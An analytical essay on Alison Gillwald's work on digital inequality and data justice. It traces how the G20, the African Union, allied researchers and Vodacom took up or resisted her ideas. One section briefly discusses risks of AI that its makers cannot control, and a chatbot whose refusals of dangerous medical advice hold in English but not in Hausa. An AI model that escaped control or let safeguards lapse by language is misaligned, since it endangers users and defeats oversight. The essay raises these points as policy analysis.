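In 2024 the T20 authors hoped that the G20 would lead this cooperation, but by February 2026 Gillwald was writing about its breakdown. Her essay on the Davos and New Delhi meetings starts from a January speech at Davos by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who admitted that the rules-based international order had not served all countries equally. He urged middle powers such as Canada to build a better one. Gillwald welcomes the admission but replies that the Majority World has long known this. She writes that many poorer countries worry less about losing the old institutions than about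 the instability that follows.

She complains that the talk at Davos was about AI in warfare and ignored how AI amplifies inequality. She expected somewhat more from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but it opened the day before her essay appeared, so she could only ask what it would achieve. She also asks what Carney's middle powers can offer the Global South that BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, does not already represent better. She had just seen, during South Africa's G20 presidency, how easily powerful countries could dilute such an agenda.

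Gillwald proposes "fundamental reform" of the multilateral system, with states taking part as equals. This would need the consent of the same governments she blames for blocking milder proposals, so it is an aim rather than a plan. Regional cooperation is a more realistic fallback. The 2023 submission calls for African countries to harmonise their regulation, which they could do without American agreement.

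### Who would pay for it

The main objection to these alternatives is that they require money and scarce skilled officials. In 2019 Gillwald and van der Spuy listed "Who should pay for global public goods?" as an open question. Gillwald partly answers it in later co-written work.

Some of the measures are cheap. Simpler licences for village networks would save regulators work, and abolishing a tax on low-cost phones takes no new staff, although the treasury loses the revenue. For public statistics, the submission proposes a global fund financed by 1% of internet domain registration fees. Brazil already pays for its digital surveys in a similar way. With roughly 400 million domain names registered worldwide at about $10 a year each, the fund would raise some $40 million a year, or around $300,000 for each of 130 developing countries. That might pay for a modest household survey in each country,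 but not for a network.

Gillwald and her colleagues also want to train regulators with help from universities and civil society, and to tax platforms more effectively, which again depends on other countries. They suggest that contributions of data would be easier to implement than the existing levies. This is doubtful, because any official can check whether a payment has arrived, while checking whether a company has handed over complete and usable data takes a specialist.

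The T20 authors concede that the larger programme would need "unparalleled investments" in human development to succeed, along with measures such as cancelling government debt. They point out that comparable solidarity over vaccines never materialised during the pandemic.

Money would not solve every problem either. Research ICT Africa's account of a 2024 event, *Governing data as a public good*, which does not carry Gillwald's name, describes how the Worldcoin project scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency. Kenya had a strong privacy law and an empowered data commissioner, but the president and the company's founder bypassed both by dealing with each other directly, which a bigger budget for the commissioner would not have prevented.

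The objection is therefore strongest against compulsory data sharing and weakest against the telecoms measures. A poor country could start by using idle spectrum, making phones cheaper and running household surveys. It could leave compulsory data sharing until it has the specialists to enforce it, or neighbours willing to share specialists.

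## How governments and other scholars responded

Officials and campaigners now use much of Gillwald's language, but her influence on them is hard to measure. She advised several of the bodies involved, and some of the ideas she uses came from other people. For example, a government that uses the term "data justice" may have taken it from her or from Linnet Taylor, who defined it.

### Responses to Gillwald by name

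The clearest response that names Gillwald is supportive, and it comes from the volume that contains her chapter, *WSIS+20* (2024), published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups. In the introduction, Alan Finlay, Valeria Betancourt and others credit her with the phrase "digital inequality paradox". They share her view that access has reinforced social inequalities and that digitalisation is amplifying them, although in the sentence citing her phrase they claim only a "potential to increase inequalities". They do not measure the change themselves, so they endorse her claim without testing it.

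They also argue that public worry about online harms has led to restrictions on access and given governments an excuse for authoritarian measures, which makes it harder for unconnected people to get online. This strengthens Gillwald's case because, if they are right, badly designed rules against harm can deepen exclusion as well as fail to end it.

Other support comes from organisations that work closely with hers. Gillwald was one of 49 listed participants at a roundtable in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) summarise the discussion in *AI Governance from the South*. They criticise voluntary codes, ethics principles and rules that deal only with risky uses of AI. They want fair access to computing power, data and skilled staff, and competition rules that restrain dominant companies in advance. The organisers included Research ICT Africa, Data Privacy Brasil and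 IT for Change, whose staff had written the 2024 T20 brief with Gillwald. The roundtable therefore shows that her allies still agree with her, but it is not evidence that she has persuaded anyone else.

The researchers discussed below have different priorities from Gillwald's, but they wrote about the dangers of AI in Africa and the Global South without responding to her work. Their disagreement with her is mostly implicit.

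### From the African Union to the G20

Gillwald influenced official policy most directly through the African Union Data Policy Framework of 2022, which her team helped to draft. The framework gives the union's 55 member states non-binding guidance on their data laws. Besides privacy and security, it covers competition, taxation and access to data, the economic questions she thinks most data rules neglect. Because she helped to write it, the framework is not independent support for her views. Governments did endorse it, but that commits them to little, so changes to their own laws would be better evidence that they agree with her.

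The idea of data justice reached the G20 through its think-tank network, the T20. In 2024 Data Privacy Brasil and India's Observer Research Foundation led the T20's task force on digital policy, whose members agreed to base all their recommendations on data justice. Data Privacy Brasil's *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy* credits the concept to Taylor and does not mention Gillwald.

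The task force then sought support from other groups that advise the G20. The groups representing civil society, workers and women signed a statement on AI with it, the São Luís Declaration. The business group took part in the talks but did not sign. The participants disagreed about how much to emphasise innovation, and some wanted softer language on the responsibilities of AI developers.

The task force also proposed a standing G20 group on data, which would have carried work over from one presidency to the next. The proposal failed, partly because the G20 has no permanent secretariat to support such a group. Data Privacy Brazil concedes that "policy victories did not come during Brazil's presidency" but considers South Africa's adoption of the language of data justice the following year a success.

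Gillwald had a larger role in 2025, when she led Research ICT Africa's support for South Africa's G20 presidency. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work. In June she organised a session at the Internet Governance Forum with South African and Canadian officials. The session report, IGF's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025), calls for governments to address collective harms and recognise data as a public good. But the listed rapporteur was one of her colleagues, so the report is weak evidence of what the officials thought.

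Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* describes the end of South Africa's G20 presidency. South Africa had tried to widen the G20's "narrow" focus on privacy and security to cover the whole AI supply chain, including the people who mine its minerals and moderate its content. "Key G20 Member States" withheld their support, and the result was a "collapsed compromise". The think tank does not name those states, but Gillwald blamed American obstruction in February 2026. The G20's earlier focus was slightly broader than this account suggests, since the 2024 leaders' declaration had also covered the dignity of workers.

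The outcome was a Chair's Statement, a summary the host country issues when members cannot agree on a joint text. The table compares the agenda Research ICT Africa describes with the statement from the presidency's AI task force, G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025).

| Topic on South Africa's agenda | In the task force's statement |
|---|---|
| Labour in mining, data labelling and content moderation | Absent |
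| Data centres' use of energy and water | Absent |
| Public statistics on digital inclusion | Absent |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Concern, and a workshop that some members attended |
| Data governance | Recognised as a foundation for equitable AI |
| Data for AI in local languages | Supported, with local ownership and fair pay |

These gaps are consistent with Research ICT Africa's account but do not prove it. Some topics may be missing because the G20's digital economy working group had already dealt with them. That group had issued its own Chair's Statement the day before, and the task force set out only "additional" themes.

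The phrase "collapsed compromise" understates how much of the agenda survived. An annex encourages technology companies to contribute to AI development in countries where they extract value from data, and supports helping small firms compete on equal terms. Participants also took note of a paper on data governance that Research ICT Africa had written with the African Union and a UN office. But the measures that would spread benefits are voluntary. Under the AI for Africa Initiative, for example, African countries would get better access to computing power, training and datasets, paid for by whoever chose to contribute. Participants also reaffirmed their commitment to risk-based regulation.

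In November the G20's leaders met in Johannesburg for a summit that the United States boycotted. According to TechCabal's *Africa at the centre*, their declaration launched the AI for Africa Initiative and endorsed "sovereign" AI for the continent, meaning AI that African countries control. The leaders also reaffirmed the G20's AI principles, including fairness, transparency and privacy. Africa was much more prominent than in earlier declarations, but TechCabal asked whether the initiative would attract substantial funding and who would run it. In Gillwald's terms, governments had accepted the aims of positive regulation without taking on any obligations. The United States, which she blamed for blocking the wider agenda, then took over the G20 presidency for 2026.

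### Testing Africa's own AI strategy

Research ICT Africa has since produced a tool for judging AI policies, the *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* (2025). Pria Chetty and Araba Sey wrote it, not Gillwald. Its nine lines of inquiry cover subjects including structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and the environment. A ministry planning a crop-advice app might use them to ask what farmers without smartphones would gain, who would profit from the farmers' data, and whether farmers could get bad advice corrected.

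In late October 2026, participants in the African School on Internet Governance, a training course in Accra, used the framework to assess the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy. They included regulators, judges, members of parliament and campaigners. Over five days they played assigned roles and negotiated a joint text line by line. Yao Sossou, a digital policy advocate who played a campaigner for children and disabled people, describes the exercise in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*.

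Sossou reports that the strategy strongly commits governments to human rights, inclusion and a fair share of AI's benefits, but offers few ways to make those promises binding, funded or enforceable. The participants responded with nine demands, including human rights impact assessments, fair procurement and secure funding. This is one person's account of a role-play, and Research ICT Africa helped run the school. However, the African Union Commission also helped run it, and its involvement makes the criticism of the union's own strategy somewhat more credible.

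African AI policies can share the weaknesses of foreign ones. Gillwald objected that nobody had to act on the ethics principles of bodies such as the OECD, and a strategy written for Africa has the same fault. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2025) warns that many of the AI strategies and ethics frameworks emerging in African countries ignore local conditions and whether governments can carry them out.

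The framework had problems too. Its questions on inequality, inclusion and human rights overlapped and produced repeated findings. A strategy contains no legal duties to test, and the assessment became precise only when participants tied each finding to a particular passage. Broad terms such as "marginalised groups" also obscured practical needs. For example, a deaf child using a school app may need captions, which a general promise of inclusion does not provide. Sossou's group asked for sample indicators and clearer boundaries between the lines of inquiry.

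Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, an unsigned article from July 2026, proposes firmer measures. The law would treat an algorithm's decisions on welfare, policing or credit as "administrative action", which must be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. A woman denied a welfare grant by an algorithm could then challenge the decision as if an official had made it. Citizen-led councils could suspend harmful systems. These proposals are negative regulation, and they face the difficulty Gillwald identified, because the woman would still need the time, money and knowledge to bring a case. The article also proposes redistributive measures, such as shared regional computing centres.

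The same article recommends that impact assessments reflect Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others. Ubuntu fits Gillwald's interest in collective rights but does not settle hard cases. Two officials who believed in it could disagree about whether to pool a village's health records for research that might help everyone or keep them private for the village's sake. Ubuntu is also only one of Africa's many ethical traditions. Gillwald's main argument doesn't depend on it, because unequal incomes and weak regulators are problems under any philosophy.

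### Are other dangers more urgent?

Gillwald worries most about people whom digital technology leaves out, while Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, worry about what much more powerful systems could do to people whether or not they are online. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can match or beat humans at economically valuable tasks, and expected such systems within five to ten years. They discuss six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the loss of local cultures, and AI that its makers cannot control.

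Their economic argument is the most direct challenge to her priorities. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour, including call centre and other online work for foreign companies. If AI can do that work, the companies may bring it home and automate it. Robots could later let them do the same with factory jobs, and most of the profits would go to the countries that build the technology.

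In Gillwald's account, a call-centre worker in Nairobi with a degree and a fast connection is one of the winners, but in this scenario she may be among the first to lose her job. Cheaper broadband would not save her job, though her government might help her by taxing the companies that replaced her. Those companies would probably be based abroad, which makes Gillwald's argument for international cooperation on tax more important.

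Getting people online can also do harm. Abungu and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, where internet use rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn money, but hate speech also spread and worsened ethnic violence. They expect AI to make manipulation more effective, especially where people trust technology and have had less schooling. This is a reason to teach new users to judge what they see and to police the platforms, but not to keep people offline.

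Gillwald and Abungu and colleagues hold positions on dictatorship that mostly support each other. Abungu and colleagues fear that governments will use AI to watch and silence opponents, and point out that many poorer countries either have no privacy law or struggle to apply it. Gillwald also thinks such laws are necessary. But critics of governments who share this fear should be careful about her proposals to share company data with the state, since records collected to plan bus routes could also reveal who attended a protest.

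Gillwald's proposals do not address the danger of losing control of AI. Developers have no foolproof way to make advanced systems act on good values. Abungu and colleagues think the worst outcome could be human extinction, and even perfectly equal internet access would not protect a country from that. Some of Gillwald's allies are dismissive of the subject. Shobhit S. and Sanjay complain that "AI safety" confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks", while Research ICT Africa would define safety by how fair a system is to the people it affects. Fairness matters, but defining safety as fairness does not make a dangerous system easier to control. The risks are also less speculative than they were in 2024, since AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

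The better argument for Gillwald's priorities is that African governments can act on them. A telecoms regulator can release unused spectrum within a year or two, while no African government has much say over how American or Chinese companies train their models. Abungu and colleagues reply that people who care about the Global South should use whatever influence they have over AI development because the stakes are high. A government could follow both pieces of advice, since releasing spectrum and negotiating over AI safety take different skills.

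Some researchers already combine the two approaches. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, include both Abungu and Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa among their authors. They count social and economic damage as a safety problem and fear that a purely technical approach would neglect it. Only 26.8% of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. Their five proposals are:

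- policies that put the human rights of the people most vulnerable to economic and social harm first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The language tests extend Gillwald's idea that people connect on unequal terms. A chatbot might refuse to give dangerous medical advice in English but give it in Hausa, so two people with the same phone and data plan would get products of different quality. But the proposals would compete with hers for money and the few available specialists, and an institute that only found faults would not give anyone access to a better product. Sharing one institute among many countries would at least keep the cost down.

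### When companies ask for African rules

Companies can also use the argument that African rules should fit African conditions. In October 2026 the mobile operator Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans published a policy paper on AI in Africa. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities*, they want rules that take account of weak infrastructure, informal economies, many languages and unequal access to technology. Much of that list is consistent with Gillwald's critique. Vodacom had already called for a distinctly African approach in *Why Africa needs to take its own approach to responsible AI*, an article that welcomed the African Union's strategy.

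The paper appeared while officials were rewriting South Africa's draft AI policy, which gave Vodacom a chance to influence it. Whitehead (2026) recounts in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* that the government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. In *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*, the technology journalist van Rooyen (2026) described the proposal as a lighter rulebook than the EU's, though Vodacom did not describe it that way. Vodacom's external affairs chief, Ayman Essam, wanted protection "balanced with innovation" and a phased approach in which rules develop along with the institutions that enforce them.

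Phasing in regulation is reasonable where regulators are as understaffed as South Africa's, and Vodacom and Bowmans base their proposals on human rights, privacy and human oversight. But a company also benefits if the stricter phases never take effect. A government could guard against this by setting the dates in law at the start and funding the regulator to meet them.

Gillwald wants mobile operators such as Vodacom to share idle spectrum and give small competitors access to their networks at cost. The Vodacom proposals that Gibson reports would impose no such duties. They concern common definitions across countries, easier movement of data across borders and a role for companies in putting the rules into practice. Smaller African firms could also benefit from these, but an operator with networks in several countries has more to gain.

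The case for urgency also relies on the kind of forecast that Gillwald criticised in 2019. Gibson reports a possible gain of $1.5 trillion for African economies by 2030, on the condition that a tenth of the world's AI market goes to Africa. But Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, so the forecast assumes a very large change within four years.

Local conditions can also justify stricter rules. Nokuthula Olorunju, whose doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town deals with AI and bias, argues that South Africa should stop waiting and adopt a binding framework based on its own constitution, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). Like Vodacom's proposal, hers is tailored to South Africa, but it would give companies enforceable duties much sooner.
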